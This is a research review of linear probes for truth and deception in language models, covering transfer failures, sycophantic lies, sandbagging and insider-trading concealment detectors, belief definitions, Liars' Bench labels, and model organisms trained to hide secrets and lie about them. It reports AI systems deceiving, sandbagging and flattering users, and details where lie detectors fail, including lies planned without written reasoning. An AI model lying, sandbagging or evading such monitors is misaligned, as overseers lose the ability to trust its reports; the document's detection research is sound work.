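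The probe's output may also have been easier to reverse on these topics. Even before any conversation, Gemma did worse on the consciousness and chakra questions than on the general ones. When a model is less certain to begin with, a smaller shift in its activations will reverse the probe's output. Some of the consciousness questions are also open to dispute, since philosophers don't agree on how to tell whether a system has experiences. The researchers included the chakra questions because their answers are clearer, but Gemma did even worse on those.

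Model size does not seem to explain the disagreement. Within the Gemma 3 family, the reversals were strongest in the 27B model, somewhat weaker in the 12B and almost absent in the 4B, possibly because the smallest model makes less use of context. But a 70B model playing Darwin did not show the large shift we would expect if larger models simply followed the speaker more. Among the Alice and Bob models, the truth was easier to recover when the base model was more capable.

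A direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers could have a model playing Darwin argue for the aether over many turns, then compare the probe's scores for the aether with its scores for other Victorian errors that had not come up. If only the aether's score rose, the repeated assertions would be responsible rather than the character. If neither rose, the reversals in Gemma would more likely be due to the topics or to how the researchers trained the probe.

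## Whether failed transfer means there is no general truth direction

A probe trained on one kind of truth often fails on another. One trained on trivia may do badly on math problems, and one trained on plain facts may miss a model's false answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. Either the model has no direction that works for both kinds, or it has one but the probe learned a different one from its training data.

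A probe can fail to transfer because there is no general truth direction, or because it relied partly on a correlate of truth. In the toy model with two features, truth has its own direction by construction, yet a probe can still reverse its labels when the correlate becomes associated with falsehood. Researchers who think there is no shared direction therefore also rely on the angles between probes and the results of training one probe on many tasks at once.

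### The case for separate directions

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models answer questions from ten datasets in their own words and marked each answer right or wrong. They found that the best place to read the activations is the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, reading there instead of at the last token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

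Most of these probes also beat chance on other datasets, but they rarely beat a simple confidence measure based on the scores the model gave to its answer's tokens. The clearest exceptions were pairs of datasets that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many "skill-specific" ways of representing truthfulness.

A probe that only matches the confidence measure adds little in practice. But the match is weaker evidence against a shared direction, because a model that represents an answer as true will probably also give that answer a high score. Reversals are also not visible in the results, since an AUROC of 0.2 counts as 0.8. A reversal would suggest that the probe had learned a confounder whose relation to truth changed between datasets.

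Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, make the fullest case that there is no general truth direction. They used seven datasets, mostly with the model Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not to or from biology or math. For most pairs of tasks, the cosine similarity between the two probes was below 0.5. When they trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, most pairs shared less than 15% of their nonzero weights.

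They also trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially whichever task they left out. Next they combined the six separate probes in a weighted sum, using labels from the seventh task to find the best weights. The result was still worse than a probe trained on the seventh task itself. This is the strongest part of the case, because if all seven tasks shared a prominent direction, each of the six probes should contain some of it, and a suitable weighted sum should recover it.

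However, the labels in both studies record whether the model's own answer was correct. Many wrong answers occur because the model lacks the fact, so its activations can't contain the truth either. A probe can then only detect signs that the model is likely to be wrong. These signs might be an unfamiliar name in a trivia question or a long chain of steps in a math problem, so there is little reason to expect the same direction for both. If the model is confidently mistaken, a probe that detects what the model takes to be true should disagree with the label. Poulis and colleagues treat the correctness of a model's outputs separately from the truth of statements it reads.

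In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by supplying the answers. They compute a direction by averaging, over 50 multiple-choice questions, the difference between the activation for the right answer and the mean activation for the wrong ones. In two small models, the directions for school science (ARC), high-school biology (from MMLU) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) have pairwise cosines between −0.15 and 0.15. The ARC direction works on related MMLU subjects but not on TruthfulQA.

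Popular belief could be a confounder that explains this failure. On a school science test, the right answer is usually what most people would say. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong, so a direction that partly tracks popular belief would do badly there even if the model also had a general truth direction.

### What the angle between two probes measures

The ARC and MMLU directions are also nearly perpendicular, yet on related MMLU subjects the ARC direction is 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. So two directions can have a low cosine similarity and still classify the same answers as correct.

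Ying and colleagues explain how. A probe for a large model has thousands of weights, but the activations vary appreciably along only a hundred or so directions. Weights on the other directions hardly affect any score, though they count fully in the cosine. The researchers therefore weight each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)],

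where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data.

Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the first of three axes and 1 along each of the others. Probe A has weights (1, 3, 0) and probe B has weights (1, 0, 3). Their ordinary cosine is 1/10, so they look nearly independent. Their variance-weighted cosine is 100/109, or about 0.92, because the first axis accounts for almost all the variation in both probes' scores.

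Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure almost perfectly predicts how well a probe transfers (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine is a much weaker predictor (R² = 0.56). Azizian and colleagues had found an even weaker relation for the ordinary cosine (R² = 0.35).

The 0.98 is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the scores the two probes give to the same test examples. The numerator of its formula is the covariance of those scores. One of the probes was trained on that kind of data and classifies it almost perfectly, so its scores closely track the labels. The more closely the second probe's scores agree with the first's, the better the second probe will do on that data. The weighted cosine removes an argument that there is no general truth direction, but it restates the transfer results without explaining them.

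The ordinary cosine also depends on how researchers compute the direction. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compares a direction for false statements with one for false beliefs expressed by a user. In six models, their cosine is 0.44 to 0.73 when both are differences in means, but Pandey puts it at about 0.1 for fitted probes. In a permutation test, the upper limit of chance values for the differences in means was 0.30 to 0.50, depending on the model, so it is unclear what cosine to expect from unrelated directions.

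Sparse probes have a similar weakness. If several numbers in the activation contain the same information, a penalty on nonzero weights tends to make the probe use one and ignore the rest, and small differences between datasets can determine which one it uses. Two probes could then use the same information but read it from entirely different numbers.

None of this affects Azizian and colleagues' transfer failures, which don't depend on a measure of angle.

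### Sycophantic lies and inverted expectations

Ying and colleagues propose that directions of every degree of generality coexist in the same model, from ones that work for all kinds of truth to ones that work for only one. They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as that a triangle has three sides
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid inference from two premises
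- fictional, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring
- ethical, where the model calls an action wrong or not wrong

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. The probes also had some success on earlier tests of strategic deception, such as one in which a model conceals an insider trade. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on two new kinds of lie.

For the sycophantic lies, the researchers first asked the model a multiple-choice science question to get its original answer. They then asked again, adding a message from a user who claims a relevant doctorate and prefers a certain option. If the model switches to the user's answer, the reply counts as a lie. The matching honest case has the same question and biography, but the user prefers the model's original answer.

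In some of these cases, the model may have been persuaded rather than lying. It changed its answer on only 8.5% of questions, and more often when its original answer was wrong or when it was less confident. A person who is unsure of an answer might also defer to a professor and sincerely adopt the new view. A probe for what the model currently takes to be true should not flag such a reply. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only cases where the original answer was correct, or only those where the model had been fairly confident. This makes persuasion a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

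Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, seems to contribute to the failure. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. The researchers suggest that post-training moves the representation of sycophancy away from the representations of other falsehoods. In the Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily, so it depends partly on how they fitted the probe.

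Pandey argues that sycophancy and lying share a mechanism, and reports that probes trained on sycophancy transfer to false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. But these probes use activations from the end of the user's message, before the model replies, and detect whether the user's claim is false. Ying and colleagues' probes use activations from the model's own reply. The two results don't conflict, because a model could represent the user's claim as false and then represent its own agreement in some other way.

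The expectation-inverted set is harder to interpret. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and true or false statements follow. Because the user expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues label the *true* statements as lies. A probe that detects literal truth should therefore have an AUROC near 0 on this set, which shouldn't count as a failure. The AUROC should be near 1 if the probe instead detects whether the reply does what the prompt calls for. The actual AUROC of about 0.55 suggests that the probes responded to both literal truth and compliance with the prompt.

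Transfer in the opposite direction supports this interpretation. A probe trained on the inverted set learns to rate false statements as honest, and its AUROC on the five ordinary kinds of truth was about 0.28. The probe had evidently learned something about literal truth, with the sign reversed, but it had also learned something else.

### What a joint probe has found

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, it performed about as well on each as the best individual probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that the individual probes had failed to find it.

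That direction can't represent literal truth, because the inverted set gives literal truth the opposite label. It can't represent obedience alone either, because in the sycophancy set the model agrees with the user in both the honest and the dishonest case. But a weighted sum of the two features fits every set. The probe's score is t + 2c, where t is +1 if the reply is true and −1 if it is false, and c is +1 if the reply does what the prompt calls for and −1 if it doesn't.

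| Dataset | Reply | Label | t | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary facts | True statement | Honest | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ordinary facts | False statement | Lie | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Expectation-inverted | False statement | Honest | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expectation-inverted | True statement | Lie | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sycophancy | Original, correct answer | Honest | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sycophancy | Switch to the user's wrong answer | Lie | −1 | 1 | 1 |

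The honest reply scores higher than the lie within each dataset, so each AUROC is 1. A probe could also detect features of one dataset's prompt and shift all of that dataset's scores up or down, so that a single threshold would work for all three. The blend is a single direction in activation space but doesn't correspond to a single concept in the model.

There may instead be a single feature that fits all the labels, such as whether the reply misleads the user given what the user expects. The joint probe's success doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

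Von Klinski and colleagues trained their probe on statements labeled by the facts, even where the prompt instructed the model to state a falsehood. Their probe also worked very well, on the same 70B model. The two groups gave opposite labels to instructed falsehoods, and each found a direction that fit its labels. The "general truth direction" a researcher finds therefore depends on which statements they label as true.

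Separate directions for separate tasks can merge in the same way. Suppose truth in trivia lies along u₁ and truth in math lies along a perpendicular direction, u₂. The sum u₁ + u₂ classifies both correctly, because trivia statements vary along u₁ and hardly at all along u₂, while math statements do the reverse. Azizian and colleagues' results fit this description. Their probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than each probe on its own task. They take this as proof that the directions are perpendicular, since overlapping directions would interfere when added. But directions that overlap and point the same way would reinforce each other, so the sum should work then too.

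Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) give a cleaner example in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. They distinguish cases where a model gives in to a user on a fact from cases where it adopts the user's opinion, and train probes to detect each.

| Model | Training data | AUROC on facts | AUROC on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
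| Gemma-3-12B | Both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Gemma seems to represent the two kinds of sycophancy in much the same way. Their difference-in-means directions have a cosine of 0.84, and a probe trained on either kind works on the other. In Llama, the cosine is −0.11 and the probes transfer poorly. The combined probe still does equally well on both kinds in Llama, so its success there isn't evidence that the model represents them in the same way.

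To tell a merged direction from a shared feature, researchers need to test a joint probe on a kind of truth that was absent from its training data. A merged direction would not be expected to work there. Azizian and colleagues ran this test with six training tasks, and the probes did badly. Liu and colleagues' probes, trained on 41 datasets, scored well above chance on new kinds of task, but well below probes tested on familiar data. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples of every kind of lie they tested it on, so its results can't distinguish the two explanations.

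Their erasure experiments provide better evidence that directions of intermediate generality exist. They removed from the activations everything that a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth, then trained new probes on the others. Each new probe still worked perfectly on its own kind of truth. On the remaining kinds, some transferred as before and others fell to chance, depending on what had been removed. Removing a single truth direction would have ruined every probe, and removing one of several fully separate directions would have left transfer among the others unchanged. Ying and colleagues also fitted a simple model of overlapping subspaces to these results, and it assigned most of the capacity to directions shared by three to six kinds of truth.

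### Whether the right direction was available in the training data

If a shared direction exists and a probe misses it, a better way of fitting the probe might find it in the same data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios and applied them to other kinds of deception, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging.

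Yoo and Skapars then split the role-play activations into their 100 largest principal components and searched for a small subset that would make the probe transfer. The probe still learned its weights only from the role-plays. It scored 0.93 on the insider-trading reports with about 15 components and 0.83 on sandbagging with 14, nearly as good as probes trained directly on those tasks.

The search used labels from the new task to choose the components, so this result doesn't prove that the probe had missed the right direction. Even if deception in the two tasks had nothing in common, about half of the 100 components would by chance have weights with the right sign for the new task, and a search using the new labels could pick the most useful of these. Testing on held-out examples from the same task doesn't rule this out, because a chance agreement between the two tasks would hold for those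 examples too.

A second experiment avoids the problem by having a language model choose the components. It read descriptions of each component, based on the role-plays that scored highest and lowest on it, and judged which components would apply to other kinds of deception. Using the 19 components it rated highest, the probe reached 0.881 on the insider-trading reports and 0.662 on sandbagging. So most of what the probe needed for the insider-trading reports was in the original data, and someone could have found it without new labels. The evidence that this is also true for sandbagging is slight.

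### Failures that depend on the layer, the task and the question

Poulis and colleagues' probes for plain statements give reversed answers on negated ones in early layers but recover in the middle of the network. This is a clear case of a direction that exists but that a researcher can miss by looking at the wrong layer. Anyone who studied only layer 7 would have concluded that truth in plain sentences and truth in negated ones have nothing in common.

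The best layer also depends on the task. For simple facts, probes became nearly perfect in the early to middle layers. They became accurate only in much later layers for arithmetic and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" with a list of five cities. When the list had only two cities, the probe succeeded in early layers, perhaps because the model can check each city separately without counting.

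Even at layer 25, a probe trained on the two-city statements had an AUROC of just 0.57 on the five-city statements, while a probe trained directly on the five-city statements reached 0.82. So some information about the answer was available, but not along the same direction. Poulis and colleagues caution that their probes may have learned task-specific features, so the 0.82 could come from cues that a statement is likely to be true, which don't require an exact count.

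Failure on the hardest arithmetic may have a different explanation. Even probes trained on statements such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" did poorly on them, and one had an AUROC of only 0.59. The model may not have worked out the answer by the last token, in which case there is no truth value for a probe to find, and the failure isn't evidence about whether the model represents truth in a general way. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer these questions, which would have helped to identify such cases.

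Transfer was strong when the arithmetic was easy. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual statements, including negated ones. In Azizian and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, probes did not transfer between math and general knowledge. The experiments used different models and layers, but also different labels. The difference in results is what one would expect if truth is more general than the signs that a model is about to make a mistake.

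Asking the model whether the statement is correct also changes the result. For simple facts, the probes trained with and without the question are almost perpendicular in many layers. With the question, the one-operation probe transfers perfectly to the simple facts, and a probe trained on two-operation equations, which transfers weakly without the question, reaches 0.96.

Perhaps the question prompts the model to evaluate a statement that it would otherwise only read. But the model is also about to answer "Yes" or "No", and the probe could be detecting that planned answer, which would take the same form for every topic. The Alice and Bob models show that a model's evaluation of a statement can differ from the answer it plans to give. Repeating the test with an instruction to answer falsely would show whether the probe tracks the evaluation or the planned answer.

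### The probe's shortcut and the model's

These failures do not show that models have no robust concept of truth, because the probe and the model are separate learners. When an image classifier relies on grass to recognize cows, the network itself has learned the shortcut, so its own concept of a cow is poor. A truth probe is a second, much simpler learner attached to a network trained for another purpose. If the probe relies on a shortcut, the network must represent the feature that the probe picked, but it may represent truth as well. A probe's failure on negated sentences, for instance, is evidence that the model lacks a robust concept of truth only if no reasonable probe succeeds on them, or if the model's own answers show the same mistakes.

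Finding out whether the model itself uses shortcuts requires testing its behavior. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test that separates what is true from what sounds true. The prompt gives examples of obviously true or false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then has to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that judges claims by how plausible they sound will do badly. During pretraining, performance jumped between the patterns expected from judging truth and from judging plausibility, rather than improving steadily.

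No probe is involved here, so the mistake is the network's. But the test shows only which concept the model applies, and the model might have others. The examples in the prompt fit "sounds true" and "true" equally well, as a probe's training data often do, so a model with both concepts could apply either. The jumps make it more plausible that the model has both, because it is unlikely to lose and relearn its concept of truth several times.

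### Information that a model encodes but may not use

A model encodes truth if its activations contain enough information to recover it, and uses it if changing that information changes the output in the appropriate way. Probes test only for encoding. Someone who thinks a concept must affect what a model does will not accept a successful probe as proof that the model has a concept of truth.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose the best one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over standard methods of choosing an answer for some kinds of question, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. The activations evidently contained information about which answer was right that the model's usual choice didn't reflect.

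Ying and colleagues tested for use by adding truth directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they compared the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and calculated

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Assuming natural logarithms, the odds in favor of the correct answer rose by about 5% in the first case and fell by about 7% in the second. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence what the model writes.

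The effects are small, and the test favors the specific directions because all the questions concern facts. Many of the specific directions came from datasets of facts, whereas the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lies. The direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm than the general one. A blend of useful and harmful directions would probably perform poorly on this test, so the result supports the view that this general direction is a blend. It doesn't rule out that the model uses some other general direction.

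The task matters too. Marks and Tegmark's directions changed whether the model judged a translation to be correct, whereas Ying and colleagues tested whether the model could produce a fact. A model could rely on a general truth feature when it evaluates a claim but use it little when it recalls a name.

Pandey's experiments also show this separation between tasks. Switching off the attention heads involved in both sycophancy and lying raised Gemma-2-2B's rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy in evaluating factual statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. In a larger Gemma model, removing the sycophancy direction from the activations raised the rate of agreement from 10.5% to 100%.

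So the model does use something along that direction, but it may not be a representation of truth. In Gemma, one end of the direction the two tasks share promotes words such as "none" and "neither", and the other promotes "yes" and "agreed". Removing a direction like this might only make it harder for the model to say no. If so, the model should also start to agree with false claims that no user has endorsed.

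## How to tell what the model itself believes

Suppose a model is playing a flat-earther and a probe rates its statement "The Earth is flat" as true. The probe is right about the model's belief if the model has sincerely adopted the role, and wrong if the model still believes the Earth is round. We can't use the probe's score to tell which is the case, because the score's accuracy is what we are trying to judge. We need another way to establish what the model believes, and many disagreements about probes stem from disagreement over which method is right.

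### Whether a language model can have beliefs

Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs of their own. In 2022 Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences of words.

Levinstein and Herrmann consider this a philosophical mistake, since it means inferring how a system works from what its training rewards. Evolution selects organisms for leaving descendants, but humans still track the truth about many things because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. A model could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. For example, a small model that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on an artificial language developed a truth direction this way.

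This reply shows only that models could have beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) accept that models may turn out to have nothing belief-like inside them, and think it would then not be very useful to describe models as having beliefs.

### Four requirements for a belief

With people, economists can measure a belief without looking inside anyone's head. One method is to ask for a probability x that a claim is true, then pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² if it is false. Someone who privately gives the claim a probability p expects to earn

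p·[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)·(1 − x²),

which is highest at x = p. If p is 0.7, an honest answer earns 79 cents on average, while claiming to be certain earns 70. This doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not want it.

Researchers can, however, read and edit a model's activations, and they can restart it from the same state as often as they like. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal mark of truth and set four requirements for it, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

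- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it gives compatible answers to related statements, including negations, combinations and paraphrases.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as one would rely on a belief, to decide what to write.

The first requirement resembles a principle from the philosophy of translation. Someone interpreting an unknown language has to assume that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Otherwise the interpreter could never match their words to the world. Researchers require uniformity partly for convenience. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but a probe would then be of little help on new subjects.

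Use is the hardest to test. If researchers edit the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should switch from "are" to "is". But the effect of editing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do, since an honest adviser and a deceiver both benefit from true beliefs but write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein give an example with a clear aim, in which a user wants to stay dry and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that the model was using the representation.

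These requirements rule out many false candidates, but they don't determine whose belief a representation captures. A feature that tracks what the current speaker believes could be coherent, work across subjects and strongly influence what the model writes. Only the accuracy requirement could exclude it, and only if the test included misinformed speakers. But that requirement applies only where we expect the model to have true beliefs, and the dispute is about whether a model playing a flat-earther still has a true belief about the Earth. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how stable beliefs must be over a conversation, so someone could accept all four requirements and still think that the conversation about chakras really changed Gemma's beliefs.

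### Belief as a way of predicting behavior

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, instead attribute beliefs based on behavior. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by supposing that it does. An internal representation may be good evidence of a belief, but a system could have the belief without one. A chess program can regularly play a certain kind of attack without containing any feature for it, because it finds each move by searching. If lying worked like this in a language model, no probe would find a signal common to the model's lies.

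Under this view, beliefs, desires and actions are linked, and knowing two of them helps us infer the third. We can guess what a dog believes about an unattended sandwich because we know it wants food. We are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires. In a plain conversation, we also have no actions to compare with its words, because the model only produces words.

Smith and colleagues describe three ways an apparent lie may not be a lie. One is that it may be a reflex, as when an opossum plays dead. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appears might have learned only that response. Another is that it may be fiction. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, in which a secret agent must hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini's false reply described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a short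 story would. When asked who was most likely to write such prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

Third, the prompt may have changed the model's belief. When the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When Gemini was playing a character from MASK, a single request to stop role-playing almost always worked. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have a lasting effect either. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself, in which case calling itself Qwen was not a lie.

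Persistence is imperfect evidence of belief, because a determined liar would also stick to the story, as the researchers acknowledge. The result may also not extend to claims about the world. A model has little evidence about its own name apart from its training and the prompt, but it has read many texts that depend on the Earth being round. The models that Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned to play historical figures usually withdrew their false scientific claims when challenged.

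### A flat-earther under four definitions

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition, so researchers who test probes use working definitions. The simplest is agreement with the correct answers. If the model says that the Earth is flat, the statement is false, whatever the model believes. This definition is easy to apply, but it counts honest mistakes as dishonesty.

The second definition is default belief, which for von Klinski and colleagues is the view that the helpful assistant consistently expresses when it has no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question from the assistant. In one prompt, they tell the model that it is a staunch flat-earther. The default assistant agrees that the Earth is a round globe, so they count the flat-earther's denial as a lie. They do this because users read the same misinformation whether or not the model was sincere. That is a good practical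 reason to want a detector for such statements, but it isn't evidence that the model disbelieves them.

A third approach is to remove whatever might be pushing the model to say something false, then ask again. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) requires the smallest change to the prompt that removes the pressure and leaves no competing incentive. For the model playing a flat-earther, the verdict depends on whether the role counts as pressure. If it does, removing the role brings back the assistant, which says the Earth is round, so the denial was a lie. If the role instead determines who is speaking, there was no pressure to remove, and the denial was sincere.

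In the fourth definition, Hollinsworth and colleagues say a model believes a claim if the model could not have done so well on its training text without learning that the claim is true. Every capable model would then believe that the Earth is round after ordinary pretraining. But the same text includes flat-earth forums, and a model has to learn what flat-earthers think to predict those.

A second version of the case distinguishes the definitions further. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model until it says in every conversation that the Earth is flat, even when the prompt assigns it no role.

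| Definition | "The Earth is flat", from a model told to play a flat-earther | The same statement, from a model fine-tuned to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct answers | False | False |
| Default belief | A lie | Honest, because the assistant now says so too |
| Answer once pressure is removed | A lie if the role counts as pressure, otherwise honest | Honest, because there is no pressure to remove |
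| Belief instilled by training | A lie, given ordinary pretraining | Honest only if fine-tuning changed the belief and not just the words |

Von Klinski and colleagues discard questions that the assistant gets wrong, so a case like the fine-tuned model would never appear in their data. Smith and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on documents about a made-up fact doesn't always make the model believe it, especially if the fact is implausible. To find out whether it did, researchers need the same tests of belief they would use on any other model.

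Hollinsworth and colleagues also accept clear evidence in the prompt as a basis for belief, such as a tool's output stating a fact. A belief has to meet only one of their three criteria, so a model could count as holding contradictory beliefs. If a tool reported that the Earth was flat, the model would count as believing this because of the prompt and the opposite because of its training.

### Labels in Liars' Bench

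The choice of definition affects the labels in any test of a probe. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) introduced Liars' Bench, a widely used collection of lies told by open models. In its simplest settings, a false answer counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and otherwise gets the question right. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes four harder settings. In one, a model has to convince the user of something untrue about itself, such as that it is human. In another, a fine-tuned model denies knowing the user's gender. In the other two, the model is told that a correct answer would help someone cause harm, for example by building a bioweapon. It picks a wrong option in one of these settings and denies knowing how to do something dangerous in the other.

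Moustafa and colleagues trained a linear probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. At the deeper of two layers, its AUROC was 0.84 on the first setting and 0.13 on the denials of dangerous knowledge, so it usually rated those lies as more honest than the honest replies. A probe trained on half of the dangerous-knowledge dataset reached 0.95 on the other half. However, every lie in that dataset is a denial of knowledge, so the probe may have learned to recognize denials.

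Some of the labels are also doubtful, because a model that gives the right answer can be labeled as lying when the official answer is wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had a model without safety refusals check the multiple-choice questions used in the setting where models pick a wrong option. It flagged the official answer as wrong for 20% of the questions, and another 10% as having several defensible answers or none. Among the replies from Llama 3.3 70B, it disputed the official answer for 13% of those labeled honest and 34% of those labeled lies.

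Even without such errors, the model may not have intended to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a question from an earlier version of this setting and required a single-letter answer. Gemma often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user's plan. That looks more like a refusal given in the required format than an attempt to deceive.

### Models that reason about what they hide

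To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues built model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to hide something. They had surveyed seven families of earlier organisms and found limited evidence that any of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For example, an organism that denies having a goal might only have learned to produce denials.

The researchers made 13 organisms, which are models trained to have a secret behavior, from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. The organisms were of seven kinds. One kind assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately answers math questions wrong when they are in English. To make an organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the secret behavior and collected the model's replies, including its written reasoning. Another model lightly edited these replies, and the researchers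 trained the organism on the edited versions without the system prompt. After training, they verified the belief by checking the organism's reasoning and discarded any reply whose reasoning didn't clearly show the secret.

Since the reasoning was part of the training data, the organisms might only be imitating it. So Cooney and colleagues tested them on tasks where the secret is relevant but no one asks about it. For example, when an English speaker asks for a French translation of "I was very pleased", the correct form of "pleased" depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms based on the newer Qwen model used the assumed gender in 78% of these cases, and those based on the older one in 60%. An earlier organism that was supposed to think the user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time. This is good evidence that the new organisms learned more than a denial.

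The researchers then compared detectors on these organisms and on ordinary models given prompts that encouraged lying. One was a probe by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), trained using instructions to be honest or deceptive. Another was Cooney's "Did you lie?" probe. A third used the output probabilities (logprobs) of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated follow-up questions instead of activations. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

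| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Output probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers tested the detectors on prompted lies from 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All the detectors did better on more capable models, so the drop on the model organisms isn't a sign that detection generally fails in stronger models.

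Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The first probe still ranked lies above honest replies much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.75. But Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and at that threshold the probe barely separated lies from honest replies on the organisms. This is a real failure, because anyone who uses a detector has to choose a threshold in advance. However, the activations contained more information than the balanced accuracy indicates.

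Fine-tuning also doesn't explain every drop in score. When the researchers put the secret about gender in the prompt of an ordinary model, the first probe and the output-probability detector still scored about 0.5, so they seem to miss this kind of lie however it arises. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that test, so its lower score on the fine-tuned versions probably comes from the training.

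Cooney and colleagues rebuilt Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe and found an apparent error in how the released code set the threshold. The method averages the probe's scores over each reply and should set the threshold using those averages, but the code used individual token scores pooled from all replies. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, but did not change how the probe ranks replies.

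### The circularity of verifying a belief

A language model that read the organisms' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies in which that reasoning revealed the secret. They acknowledge that this is circular, since labeling a statement as a lie requires showing that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. Any test with verified labels therefore contains only lies that some method can already detect. The model we would most want to catch, one that hid its belief in every setting, would never be included.

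Smith and colleagues worry about a related problem with using a model's reasoning to label its lies. If every lie in the data comes with reasoning that mentions it, a detector might learn to recognize the written intention and miss lies that the model plans without writing the intention down.

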